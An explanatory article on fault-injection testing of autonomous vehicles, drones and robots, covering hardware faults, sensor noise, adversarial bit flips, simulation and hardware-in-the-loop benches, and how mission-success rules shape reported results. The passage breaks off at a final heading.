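# Testing autonomous systems under combined hardware faults, sensor noise and adversarial inputs

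## What is tested and what can disturb it

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, drone or delivery robot, senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out with no human at the controls. Engineers test these systems by introducing disturbances and checking whether the system still completes its task. A disturbance can be a hardware fault, such as a corrupted value in the onboard computer; sensor noise, which degrades the readings; or an adversarial input, of the kind an opponent would prepare. Most published tests apply one kind of disturbance at a time, although a vehicle in service can meet several on the same trip, such as rain on the lens and a failing memory chip.

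The numerical examples use an invented delivery robot that must drive a 1 km route along city pavements in ten minutes. At its cruising speed of 2 m/s, the route takes 500 seconds, which leaves 100 seconds to spare. The robot reads its sensors ten times a second, so it moves 20 cm between readings. It needs 1 m to stop from full speed.

### The loop

The robot's sensors are a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), a satellite receiver and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Perception software uses their readings to compute the robot's position and list nearby objects. Planning software picks a path and a speed. Control software compares the plan with the robot's actual motion and sends commands to the actuators, here the motors, brakes and steering. The robot's movement then changes what the sensors measure next.

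That last step makes the system a closed loop. In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022) describe it as data flowing from the environment through sensing, computing and action back to the environment, and point out that a fault at any stage can travel round the loop. The stages need not be separate programs, and the loop stays the same when a single neural network maps inputs to actions. In some systems, one network turns camera images into driving commands. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a shift towards vision-language-action models, which map images and a written instruction to movements.

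### One wrong value on its way round

In engineering, a fault is a defect or disturbance in a part, an error is the wrong internal value that the fault causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour of the whole system.

Suppose the robot stores the distance to the nearest obstacle as a whole number of centimetres, and a parked bicycle stands 3 m ahead, so the memory holds 300. Then the bit worth 4,096 flips. This flip is a fault, and it causes an error in the stored distance, which is now 4,396 cm, or almost 44 m. The planning software keeps the speed at 2 m/s for a tenth of a second, until a fresh reading replaces the wrong number with 280. The robot then brakes and stops 1.8 m short of the bicycle, so the error does not lead to a failure.

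If a pedestrian steps out 1.1 m ahead, a robot with a correct reading stops with 10 cm to spare. If the same flip corrupts a single reading, the robot travels another 20 cm at full speed, has 90 cm left in which to brake, and hits the pedestrian at about 0.6 m/s, although the error is no larger and lasts no longer than in the bicycle case. The robot also hits the bicycle if the error lasts longer. For example, if the wrong distance is stored in a map that the software refreshes only every two seconds, the robot reaches the bicycle after 1.5 seconds, before the map is refreshed.

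*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which standardised much of this vocabulary, gives two reasons why many errors never become failures. One is the system's structure, especially any redundancy in it, whether or not the designers intended it. The other is the system's behaviour, since it may never use the wrong value or may overwrite it before using it.

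Both reasons apply to driving software. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used DriveFI to inject computing faults into simulated cars that ran driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. The tests included no added sensor noise and no attacker. Most of the errors died out because fresh sensor data kept arriving, a Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with a prediction, limited the effect of any single bad value, and a controller smoothed out sudden changes in the commands. Often there was also nothing nearby for the car to hit. In a few runs, the software misclassified an object for as many as eight frames in a row and then recovered.

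In the same experiments, some errors grew. When the researchers corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive frames, the car sped up and the software then braked harder than in an undisturbed run until the effect was gone. In another run, the timing of a burst of the same length left the car too little time to stop. The safety margin is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop. On a simulated motorway, at 33.5 m/s, another car changed lanes and cut this margin from 20 m to 2 m. A single throttle command of 0.6 instead of 0.2 at that point led to an accident.

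The harm an error does also depends on where it enters. Wan and colleagues flipped one bit per flight in the computations of a simulated drone, with no other disturbance. Flips in perception did less harm than flips in planning or control. Perception built a map from many small cells, so the neighbours of one bad cell were still correct, whereas a planned path or a motor command has no such redundancy.

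How often a stage runs is also part of the explanation. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected bit errors into an agent that carries out tasks in Minecraft. A large language model breaks the task into subtasks, and a smaller network then chooses each movement, often for hundreds of steps per subtask. Task success dropped sharply once about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong in the planner. For the movement controller, the drop came at about 1 in 10,000, a rate 5,000 times higher. The controller can correct a bad movement at the next step, but a bad plan misdirects everything that follows. The planner is also more sensitive because a few very large values inside the language model magnify its errors. The exact thresholds come from a game and should not be applied to street driving, but the principle that a loop repairs only what it recomputes probably does apply there. The effect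 of timing also matched the driving result, with errors doing little harm while the agent wandered in search of trees and much more once it had to strike a particular trunk.

### Accident or opponent

The three disturbances differ most in what determines when and where they occur. Radiation, low supply voltage and ageing cause hardware faults at rates set by physics. Sensor noise is unintended measurement error, such as random scatter, slow drift or the effect of rain, and its frequency could in principle be measured too. An opponent chooses an adversarial input, and its place and timing, to make the system fail.

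This changes what a probability can mean. Write x for one particular disturbance, with its type, its place and its moment. Let q(x) be the chance that nature produces x on a given trip, and h(x) the chance that the trip fails once x has happened. If accidental disturbances are so rare that two never coincide, the chance that they spoil a trip is

P(failure) = Σ q(x) × h(x),

summed over every x. The delivery robot takes 5,000 readings on its route. Suppose that at exactly one of them, when the pedestrian steps out, a wrong distance means a collision. A corruption that strikes one reading at random has a 1 in 5,000 chance of striking that one. If such corruptions occur on one trip in 1,000, the robot hits somebody for this reason on one trip in five million.

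An attacker can watch the pavement and wait for a pedestrian, so the factor of 5,000 disappears: the attacker picks the x with the highest h(x) among those within reach. The factor of 1,000 also drops out, with nothing to replace it, because how often anyone attacks delivery robots depends on motive and cost, which no test bench measures. A test with an adversarial input can therefore support only a conditional claim, that an attacker with certain means would succeed in a certain share of attempts. The threat model states those means (what the attacker knows, can reach and can change), and the share can't be interpreted without it.

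DriveFI found very different hazard rates with random and targeted fault injection. Jha and colleagues defined a safety hazard as coming within 1 m of the obstacle ahead or leaving the lane. About 5,000 random injection experiments, run over several weeks, produced no hazards. When the researchers used a statistical model of the car to choose which faults to inject and when, 82% of the injected faults produced a hazard. They were looking for dangerous accidents rather than attacks, but they selected faults much as an opponent would. Neither result gives a crash rate, because the 82% covers only faults the model had already marked as harmful, and 5,000 random experiments are too few to catch something very rare.

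Many test programs inject random faults by flipping every bit with equal probability, but real hardware errors are not uniform. In Xie and colleagues' circuit analysis, low voltage produced errors more often in the high-order bits, where an error changes a number most. Wan and colleagues describe low-voltage memory failures that recur in the same cells. A test campaign with uniform flips estimates q(x) correctly only if the hardware fails uniformly too.

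A flipped memory bit can result from an accident, such as a cosmic ray strike, or from an attack, such as Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs the rows beside it. Avižienis and colleagues classed cosmic rays as natural faults and the deliberate heating of a memory chip as a malicious one. Sensor failures can also have either kind of cause. Feng and colleagues note that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can produce the same lidar failure.

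A chosen bit flip may be physically identical to a random one, but it can be expected to do more damage. In 2019 Rakin, He and Fan reported in *Bit-Flip Attack* that 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that for many networks even 100,000 random flips of sign bits do not consistently lower accuracy. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that a uniformly random flip almost always does little harm, but that chosen flips reduced each of ten networks to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, typically with 24 flips or fewer. They assumed that every flip landed where the attacker wanted it. All three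 papers tested networks on fixed data, without a vehicle or a closed loop, so the figures measure damage to a component rather than mission failures.

A robot responds the same way to a given bit flip at a given moment whether a hardware fault or an attacker caused it, so one experiment can inform both a safety case and a security case. However, how often that flip occurs depends on the cause, so a frequency estimated for random faults does not apply to attacks. If a test report does not say how the bit flips were selected, readers cannot tell which kind of claim the result supports.

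### Golden runs and campaigns

To judge the effect of a disturbance, testers need to compare the disturbed run with an undisturbed one, called a golden run. One golden run is rarely enough, because simulated traffic and software timing vary from run to run. Jha and colleagues made 50 for each driving scenario. The car's median closest distance to an obstacle ahead was 16 m in one scenario with NVIDIA's software and 11.19 m in one with Baidu's. No golden run produced a hazard, so they could reasonably attribute the hazards in later runs to the faults they injected. If the delivery robot had missed its ten-minute limit on 3 of 100 undisturbed trips, 3 misses in 100 disturbed trips would not be evidence of harm.

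The opposite omission is also common. *Alpha* (2026), a study of fault injection for robot arms directed by language models, criticises recent benchmarks in that field for overwhelmingly reporting success in undisturbed conditions. Those results come from golden runs, with no disturbed runs to compare them to.

A campaign is a planned set of test runs with stated disturbances, scenarios and repetitions. In DriveFI, the tester writes a configuration file that specifies the fault type, the parts to corrupt, the number of faults and the driving scenario. The tool performs the golden runs, records what the software computes during them, and draws up a fault plan that lists which instruction or variable to corrupt, when, and to what value. It then injects the faults, which is slow because each injection requires a complete drive. For faults in the graphics processor, 800 runs of a single scenario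 took 2.7 days.

### From circuit boards to driving simulators

Fault injection is older than autonomous vehicles. In the 1970s engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and observed what the computer did. Later they bombarded chips with radiation, and later still they wrote software that changed values in memory to imitate a hardware fault without damaging anything.

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper, extended fault injection to whole simulated cars. It connected its tool, the Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector, to CARLA, an open simulator of city driving, where a neural network steered a car using images from one forward-facing camera. The tool could inject four classes of fault.

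| AVFI's class | What the injector changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensor readings and other measurements | A camera image altered on its way to the network |
| Hardware | Bits in processors, sensors or communication links, flipped or stuck | A corrupted control command |
| Timing | The arrival of data: late, lost or out of order | Network output held back for several frames |
| Machine learning | The parameters of the neural network | Noise added to its weights |

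AVFI groups faults into four classes by where they enter the system rather than by how they are selected, so fog, a broken camera and a damaged road sign all count as data faults. The first results covered the success rate of navigation missions and traffic violations per kilometre. Violations rose markedly when the researchers delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds at the simulator's 15 frames per second. The published charts treat sensor faults and delays separately and do not show the combined effect of any two classes.

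The same group soon extended the work. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes how AVFI led to Kayotee, which could flip bits directly in the state of the main and graphics processors, and then to DriveFI. *FaultGene* (2026) describes delayed sensor data, misaligned sensors and bit flips in both types of processor on a hardware-in-the-loop bench, where a real onboard computer drives through a simulated world.

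## How simulation and hardware-in-the-loop test benches work

A test bench keeps some parts of the loop real and simulates the rest. *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio, 2023) describes four set-ups, three of which depend on assumptions about the parts they simulate.

| Set-up | Control program | Onboard computer | Vehicle and surroundings | What the tester has to assume |
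|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop (MIL) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | The equations match the vehicle and the finished program |
| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | Real | Simulated | Simulated | The vehicle model is accurate, and the stand-in computer behaves like the real one |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | Real | Real | Simulated | The vehicle model is accurate, and connecting the simulator does not disturb inputs and outputs |
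| Real vehicle | Real | Real | Real | Nothing about models |

A model-in-the-loop (MIL) test represents the delivery robot as a set of equations for its motion and its braking rule. The test can show that the rule applies the brakes too late for a robot that needs 1 m to stop, but it can't reveal a programming mistake because it doesn't run the program.

A SIL test runs the actual program, either on an ordinary computer or on an emulator, which is software that imitates the robot's processor. An ordinary computer can show whether the program calculates the right commands, but not whether they would arrive on time, because it may be much faster than the robot's computer. For example, *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) connects OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, to the CARLA driving simulator.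 The disturbance is a pair of flipped bits in OpenPilot's neural network, and each drive lasts 60 seconds, in steps of about 10 ms.

A hardware-in-the-loop test adds the real onboard computer to the simulation, so testers can corrupt its registers and see what happens when its processor falls behind. The simulator usually still replaces the physical sensors and supplies their readings. Dirt on a lens or a laser pointed at a lidar can then enter the test only as altered data, and the result depends on how well the alteration is modelled.

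Tests on the real vehicle include everything, but they are hard to repeat. The 2024 preprint *A Chip-Level Testing Platform of Unmanned Vehicle Autopilot Systems* points out that testers can hardly make the same fault start at the same moment and with the same severity on several flights. A fatal fault also wrecks the aircraft.

### Ten faults in a small drone

Mandrioli and colleagues found that earlier research had largely assumed that each of the four set-ups exposes everything the previous one does, and more. They checked this assumption on the Crazyflie, a small open-source quadcopter.

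The researchers put ten faults into the drone's software, one at a time, and repeated the same ten-second flight with each. The drone had to climb to half a metre and then make sideways steps of 20 cm. They ran the flight on an emulator (SIL), on the drone's own processor connected to simulated physics (HIL), and in the air. They left out model-in-the-loop (MIL) tests because they could reproduce only four of the ten faults in them. Most of the faults were programming mistakes of kinds that robot developers report in surveys, and one imitated a slow hardware clock. The tests included no added sensor noise and no attacker. A flight counted as impaired if the drone strayed further from its commanded position than in fault-free flight, with some allowance for normal variation.

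| Fault | SIL | HIL | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands rounded down to zero | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Starting position wrong by 1.5 m | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Rotation data taken from a queue that other code also reads | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Values in the position estimator updated in the wrong order | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Accelerometer bytes swapped | Impaired | Normal | Impaired |
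| Two gyroscope axes swapped | Impaired | Normal | Impaired |
| Motor command stored as a fraction but read as a whole number | Impaired | Impaired | Normal |
| Position estimator timed by the software clock instead of the sensor | Impaired | Normal | Normal |
| Camera interval measured with a different timer | Impaired | Normal | Normal |
| Software clock running at 800 Hz instead of 1,000 Hz | Normal | Normal | Impaired |

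Six faults impaired the drone's real flight. The software-in-the-loop (SIL) set-up exposed five of them and gave three false alarms. The hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) set-up, although it used the drone's real processor, exposed only three and gave one false alarm.

The HIL bench missed the swapped bytes and axes because the researchers fed simulated readings into the program at a point after the code that reads the sensor chip, so the faulty lines never ran. In the SIL set-up they emulated the chip as well, so the program executed those lines. Two of the SIL false alarms occurred because the emulator distorted time, which caused parts of the program that stay in step on the real drone to drift apart.

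Neither test bench exposed the slow clock. Both advanced the simulated physics in step with the drone's own clock, so when the clock slowed down, the simulated effects of gravity and momentum slowed with it and the program detected no mismatch. In real flight, the physics kept its normal pace and the drone flew worse.

Dedicated hardware can remove some of these blind spots. The bench in *A Chip-Level Testing Platform of Unmanned Vehicle Autopilot Systems* replaces the autopilot's sensors with a programmable chip, wired to the autopilot's pins, that sends the same digital signals. The autopilot software runs unmodified, including the code that reads the sensors, and the vehicle model is synchronized to a real-world clock. Such a bench should expose both the swapped readings and the slow clock, though nobody has run the ten Crazyflie faults on it.

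Even the real flight did not reveal the wrongly ordered update, because the control loop corrected its effects. Mandrioli and colleagues warn that a fault like this could still matter in other conditions, such as wind.

The results cover ten faults on one drone, most of them tested in only one flight each, so they can't give general detection rates for software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop testing. The reasons the benches missed faults do generalise, because no bench can expose a fault in code it bypasses. Mandrioli and colleagues therefore advise engineers to build benches that leave out different things, rather than make every bench as realistic as possible.

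### One cycle through a driving bench

*ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the HIL approach to cars. Its Autonomous Driving Digital Twin consists of two computers joined by a network cable. (A digital twin is a simulation built to match a particular real system.) A workstation runs CARLA, and the driving software runs on a Jetson, a compact NVIDIA computer designed to be built into machines.

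CARLA starts each cycle by rendering the car's camera images and sending them to the Jetson. It does this ten times a second, with either six camera streams or three at a higher resolution. In the modular version of the driving software, a perception network merges the images into a view from above, a planner computes a path, and a controller turns the path into driving commands. The Jetson sends these commands to the workstation 100 times a second, or about ten for every set of images. CARLA applies them to the car and renders the next images.

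Testers can disturb this cycle in four ways:

- **Delay.** They change the timestamps on the camera data, so that images appear to arrive late or out of order.
- **Dropped frames.** The perception software tolerates a limited delay. Beyond that limit, the bench treats the frame as lost.
- **Misalignment.** They alter the stored position and angle of a camera, as if somebody had knocked it. An error of one degree shifts an object 30 m away by about half a metre.
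- **Bit flips.** They flip bits in the registers of the Jetson's main or graphics processor, and the wrong values pass into later calculations.

A car travelling at 15 m/s normally covers 1.5 m between sets of images. If one set is lost, the car covers 3 m, and the controller issues about twenty commands based on the same view. At a drop rate of 10%, the car loses one set a second on average. If the losses are independent, it loses two in a row roughly once every ten seconds and then travels 4.5 m without new images.

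Delays can also arise without any injection, when the onboard computer is too slow or runs two tasks in the wrong order. A pure simulation can hide these delays because many simulators pause the simulated world until the driving software has finished calculating, so an answer that takes 250 ms has the same effect as one that takes 80 ms. If the delivery robot's computer normally needs 80 ms to recognise a pedestrian but takes 250 ms when it overheats, then on a real pavement the robot travels another 34 cm at full speed during the extra 170 ms. It had only 10 cm to spare when the pedestrian stepped out 1.1 m ahead, so it would now hit her, although it would still stop in time in the paused simulation.

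A HIL bench reveals the problem only if its simulation keeps running while the computer works. The Crazyflie bench halted the drone's processor every millisecond to update the physics. Mandrioli and colleagues note that this kind of bench can't show events that happen faster than its synchronisation step.

### Tests written by a language model

Engineers also have to write the tests. To study dropped frames during overtaking, for example, they must decide when the fault starts, how severe it is and where the other cars are, so that the fault could affect the car's driving and the traffic stays plausible. *FaultGene* uses a language model to write the tests. Two of its developers, Chaoran Yuan and Fadi Kurdahi, also worked on ADDT.

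The model takes an ordinary traffic scenario, written as a short program in a language called Scenic, along with the type, starting condition and severity of a fault. It rewrites the program to include the effects of the fault, keeping the same road, vehicles and manoeuvre.

To train the language model, the researchers had it write draft tests and ran each draft on the bench. A second model, capable of analysing video, scored each run for features such as the type of road or a car cutting in. A draft failed if its scores differed too much from those of a run that engineers had prepared by hand. It also failed if it didn't run, if the traffic became deadlocked, or if the fault had no effect on safety. The language model was given the reasons for the failure and tried again until the draft passed. The researchers repeated this for 600 combinations of scenario and fault, then fine-tuned the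 model on the corrected drafts. They kept 200 other combinations for evaluation. After training, the model writes each test in a single pass and no longer needs a hand-made run for comparison.

Fine-tuning made far more of the tests usable. For the modular driving system, 68% of the original model's programs compiled and 81% of those ran properly, so about 55% were usable. After fine-tuning, 96% compiled and 93% of those ran properly, so about 89% were usable. For PilotNet, a single network that turns front-camera images into steering commands, the usable share rose from about 53% to 85%.

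The training procedure rejected drafts in which the fault did no harm, so the model learned from tests in which the fault mattered. A success rate on the model's tests therefore does not estimate how often a typical fault of that type would spoil a drive.

*FaultGene* compares success rates on the generated tests with earlier ADDT results at four levels of dropped camera frames. These runs had no bit flips or attacks. Each cell gives two percentages, the first from ADDT and the second from the generated tests.

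| System and manoeuvre | 1% dropped | 2% dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, sharp turn | 100.00 / 99.58 | 99.58 / 98.60 | 96.25 / 94.83 | 88.75 / 86.18 |
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.58 / 97.92 | 99.58 / 96.05 | 97.92 / 95.91 | 94.16 / 92.37 |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.08 / 94.83 | 87.50 / 85.25 | 73.75 / 71.69 | 54.58 / 62.33 |
| PilotNet, lane following | 100.00 / 100.00 | 100.00 / 99.37 | 94.16 / 95.27 | 90.33 / 88.45 |
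| PilotNet, sharp turn | 98.39 / 99.17 | 98.39 / 98.12 | 92.58 / 91.86 | 84.60 / 82.56 |

Overtaking suffers most, probably because the car must track other vehicles while it changes lanes. Most pairs of figures differ by less than three percentage points. The largest gap, almost eight points, is for overtaking with 10% of frames dropped, where the software looks better in the generated tests than in ADDT. This error is a particular problem because the software is also weakest in that condition.

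*FaultGene* claims only that the generated tests preserve the order of vulnerability, with overtaking worst, sharp turns in between and vehicle following most robust. The figures support the full order only at 5% and 10%. Overtaking is worst at every level in both sets of tests, but at 1% turning does slightly better than vehicle following in both sets, and at 2% the two are tied on ADDT.

A ranking like this can help engineers decide what to test first. If they have a week on the bench, they should spend more of it on overtaking. But they can't use the ranking to decide whether the software is good enough. If a company requires at least 60% success when overtaking with 10% of frames dropped, the software passes on the generated tests, with 62.33%, and fails on ADDT, with 54.58%. The comparison also doesn't establish that the generated tests would rank two versions of the software correctly,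 because it ranks only manoeuvres.

The reference figures, which are ADDT's results for the modular system, are the same in both papers, although Yu and colleagues describe a planner that chooses from a grid of candidate paths and *FaultGene* describes one based on a small neural network. If the planner did change, the two sets of tests ran on different software, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Neither paper gives the number of runs behind each percentage.

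In separate runs from the dropped frames, the researchers injected one, three or five bit flips into perception, planning or control. Control faults did the most harm and perception faults the least, both on ADDT and in the generated tests. On ADDT, the success rate for sharp turns fell from 90.67% with one control fault to 66.90% with five. *FaultGene* attributes the greater harm from control faults to the controller's direct link to the steering and brakes. That may not be the whole reason, because a wrong command lasts only 10 ms before the next one replaces it. The system's PID controller also keeps a running total of past deviations, and an error in that total could last much longer.

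Perception was also the least sensitive stage in Wan and colleagues' drone. But in Xie and colleagues' Minecraft agent, the planner was more fragile than the movement controller, so engineers have to measure how sensitive each stage is in their own system.

### Run time and cost

*FaultGene* estimates that a run on the ADDT bench takes 12 minutes, two to set up and ten to execute. An engineer needs about 12 hours to prepare tests for a new type of fault, and the language model needs ten minutes. For R runs and K types of fault, the total time in hours is

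prepared by hand: 0.2R + 12K

prepared by the model: 0.2R + K/6

A campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault takes 200 hours of bench time. Preparation adds 240 hours by hand or 3.3 hours with the model, for totals of 440 and 203.3 hours. Using the model makes preparation 72 times faster but the whole campaign only 2.16 times faster.

The advantage shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 100 runs and the same 20 types of fault, the model makes the campaign about 11 times faster, but with 10,000 runs it saves only about a tenth of the time. All these numbers are based on estimates rather than timed campaigns, and they leave out the training stage, when engineers had to prepare reference runs by hand.

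Once preparation takes little time, using more benches shortens testing further. *FaultGene* puts the hardware for one bench below $5,000 and the price of a test car above $50,000, before insurance and safety staff. Ten benches would therefore cost less than one car and would finish the 1,000 runs in 20 hours.

A test can run faster on real hardware than in software. The guide to reproducing the drone experiments in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio, 2025) gives a run time of up to 12 hours for the ten-second flight on the emulator and less than a couple of hours on the real processor. The emulator is slower because it has to imitate every step of the processor in software. *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the same problem with a neural-network chip that did not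 yet exist. A software simulation of the faulty chip driving a car had not finished after more than a week, so the researchers built the design on programmable hardware and put that in the loop.

Speed matters most for rare failures, which can take thousands of runs to find. Testers can try many faults in a fast simulation, repeat the suspicious ones on a HIL bench, and test a small sample on the real vehicle. But if the simulation misses a fault, as both benches missed the slow clock in the Crazyflie tests, that fault never reaches the later stages. Some bench and vehicle runs should therefore use faults that looked harmless in simulation.

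### From the bench to the field

*Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins* points out that a simulation is only as useful as its ability to predict what happens in the real world. Anyone applying a bench result to vehicles in service needs to check that ability first, and realistic graphics are not enough evidence of it.

When Mandrioli and colleagues flew the Crazyflie 30 times without injecting faults, four flights crashed immediately for no apparent reason. The manufacturer suggests that moving parts in the inertial sensor sometimes stick. The simulated flights could not reproduce these crashes because they gave the same result every time. The success rate was therefore 100% on the bench but about 87% in the air. The 26 successful flights also differed by up to 10 cm at a given moment, and the drone wobbled unpredictably at take-off in turbulence that the simulated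 physics left out.

Engineers also need to check the vehicle model against the real vehicle. If the simulated delivery robot always stops within 1 m, but the real one needs 1.2 m on wet paving, any near miss on the bench with less than 20 cm to spare would be a collision on a wet street. Engineers can measure the difference with a few braking tests. Checking the camera images takes more work, because a perception network may make different mistakes on simulated images than on real ones. One way is to photograph a real street, rebuild the scene in the simulator and compare what the network detects in each.

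Timing on the bench also has to match timing in the vehicle, where the computer may run hotter or share its processor with other programs. Yu and colleagues checked only computing latency, the time the software takes to produce a result, against the real world. That check supports their use of the bench for timing problems, but it does not establish whether a real car, like the simulated one, would fail to overtake in about 45% of attempts when it loses a tenth of its camera frames.

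The injected fault must also resemble the real one. A bench can drop 10% of frames at random, but a loose cable may repeatedly deliver every frame for 45 seconds and then lose 50 in a row. Both average 10%, but the second leaves the car without new images for five seconds at a time.

Even if all these parts match, the most direct evidence comes from repeating some of the disturbed runs on the real vehicle, on a closed course with soft obstacles. The sample should include runs that went well on the bench. If engineers repeat only the failures, they will find the bench's false alarms but not the faults it missed. In the Crazyflie study, five of the eight faults that impaired the SIL flight also impaired the real one, as did one of the two that had looked harmless. On the HIL bench, three of the four faults that impaired the flight also impaired the real one, as did three of the six that had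 looked harmless. Repeating only the failures would have made the HIL bench look more trustworthy than SIL, at 75% against 63%, and hidden the three faults it had missed.

In 2023, Mandrioli and colleagues knew of only one other study that compared test set-ups. In that study, Stocco and colleagues examined how simulated physics changes the failures that testers see. Most of the faults in the Crazyflie study were programming mistakes. None involved random bit flips, bad weather or attacks, so the study can't show how well a bench predicts their effects on a real vehicle.

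## How mission success is defined

After a test campaign, the tester needs a rule for sorting the recorded vehicle runs into successes and failures. The mission success rate is the share of valid runs classed as successes. Published tests use different rules, and changing the rule can change this rate as much as a disturbance does.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 disturbed trips, with these invented outcomes:

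| Outcome | Trips |
|---|---|
| Arrived on time, touched nothing | 70 |
| Arrived late, touched nothing | 8 |
| Arrived on time after touching an obstacle | 6 |
| Stopped safely before the destination | 10 |
| Crashed and did not arrive | 6 |

Four reasonable rules give four success rates for the same trips:

| Rule | Trips that count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive on time | 70 + 6 | 76% |
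| Arrive on time and touch nothing | 70 | 70% |
| Arrive at any time and touch nothing | 70 + 8 | 78% |
| Touch nothing | 70 + 8 + 10 | 88% |

A shop that refunds late deliveries may care most about the 76% figure, while pedestrians may care most about the 88% figure. But readers who see "88% success" without the rule for counting successes probably won't realize that it counts ten robots that never arrived as successes.

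The rule can also determine whether a software update looks like an improvement. Suppose an update makes the robot less likely to stop, so that six of the ten safe stops become on-time arrivals without contact and the other four become crashes. The share of trips that arrive on time rises from 76% to 82%, while the share that touch nothing falls from 88% to 84%.

### The parts of a success rule

A complete rule for mission success specifies the goal, the time limit, which events make a run a failure, how a safe stop counts, and which runs are valid.

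The goal needs a tolerance because no vehicle stops at an exact point. Two papers that use the CARLA simulator define arrival differently. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) counts a car as having arrived once it is within 2 m of the goal. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows 5 m but requires the car to be standing still. A car that passes 1 m from the goal at full speed therefore meets only the first criterion.

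Time limits vary as well. The paper that introduced the simulator, *CARLA* (2017), gave each car the time it would need to follow the best route at 10 km/h. *Generative Planning* bases its limit on a speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h). On a 770 m route the limits are 277 and 154 seconds, so a car that takes 200 seconds meets the first limit but not the second. The choice of limit matters especially in disturbed runs, because many disturbances slow a vehicle down without stopping it.

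Early rules differed most in how they treated collisions. Under the 2017 CARLA rule, a collision was logged but didn't end the run, so a car that hit something still succeeded if it reached the goal on time. AVFI, the fault injector built on CARLA, similarly defined its mission success rate as the percentage of navigation missions that the car completes within a fixed time, so this rate alone doesn't show whether the car hit anything during a successful mission. Jha and colleagues counted accidents and traffic violations per kilometre separately. They also measured the time from a fault to the violation it caused, since a longer delay gives the system more chance to correct itself.

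*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter benchmark called NoCrash. A run succeeds only if the car reaches the goal within the time limit, and any collision above a fixed magnitude ends the run as a failure. This also makes infractions easier to count, because when a run continues after an accident, it is unclear whether a car that leaves the road and then hits a wall has committed one infraction or two. For the delivery robot, AVFI's rule gives a success rate of 76% and the NoCrash rule gives 70%, or slightly more if some of the six contacts are too light to count.

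In the NoCrash benchmark, a run can count as a success even if the car runs a red light. One of the networks that Codevilla and colleagues tested succeeded in 97.33% of its runs in an empty town, despite a traffic-light violation rate of 47%. Later benchmarks treat such violations as failures. In Bench2Drive, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it, a route counts as a success only if the car arrives within the allotted time and obeys every traffic rule.

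Two systems can also fail in different ways, so which one ranks higher can depend on whether testers count arrivals or collisions. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network on 10 hours and on 100 hours of driving, then tested both versions in an unfamiliar empty town with unfamiliar weather, without injected faults or attacks. The 10-hour version succeeded in 90.67% of runs and crashed in 5.33%, while the 100-hour version succeeded in only 55.33% but crashed in 2.67%. The 100-hour version ran out of time in 42% of runs, and the researchers found that more training data made the car more likely to stop and never start again.

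Even a breakdown of failures by cause can mislead, because a run that ends in a crash can no longer time out. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a driving network that had few timeouts because most of its runs ended in a collision.

A safe stop is harder to classify. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) models a drone that collects objects and carries them to a drop zone. It counts an emergency landing as a mission failure because the drone has to return to its landing site. *Dreaming Across Towns* ends a run if the car stays below 1 km/h for ten seconds, so a car that pulls over because its camera has failed is treated the same as one that is stuck.

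If a delivery robot loses its camera, stopping is usually the right response. Scoring that stop the same as a crash gives developers a reason to make the robot keep driving. But if every safe stop counts as a success, a robot that never leaves the depot scores 100%. Reporting safe stops as a separate category avoids both problems.

Testers also have to check that the stop was safe. *Avis* (2021), a tool that injects sensor faults into simulated drones, exposed a case in which an accelerometer fault during the climb triggered an automatic landing. The autopilot overestimated its altitude, and the drone crashed. A tester who checked only whether the landing mode had started would have recorded a safe stop.

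The success rate covers only valid runs. A run is invalid if the test equipment spoiled it, for example because the simulator crashed before the robot set off. Testers may also wrongly discard runs that the disturbance spoiled. If an injected fault freezes the robot's computer, the log ends early and the run looks incomplete, even though the test was meant to reveal such a freeze. Discarding runs can also raise the success rate without any change in the robot. Suppose the robot arrives on time and touches nothing in 70 of 100 runs, and makes a safe stop in ten others. Treating the safe stops as invalid raises the success rate from 70% to about 78% (70 of 90). Testers should therefore set the exclusion rule before the first run and report how many runs they excluded.

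### Graded scores

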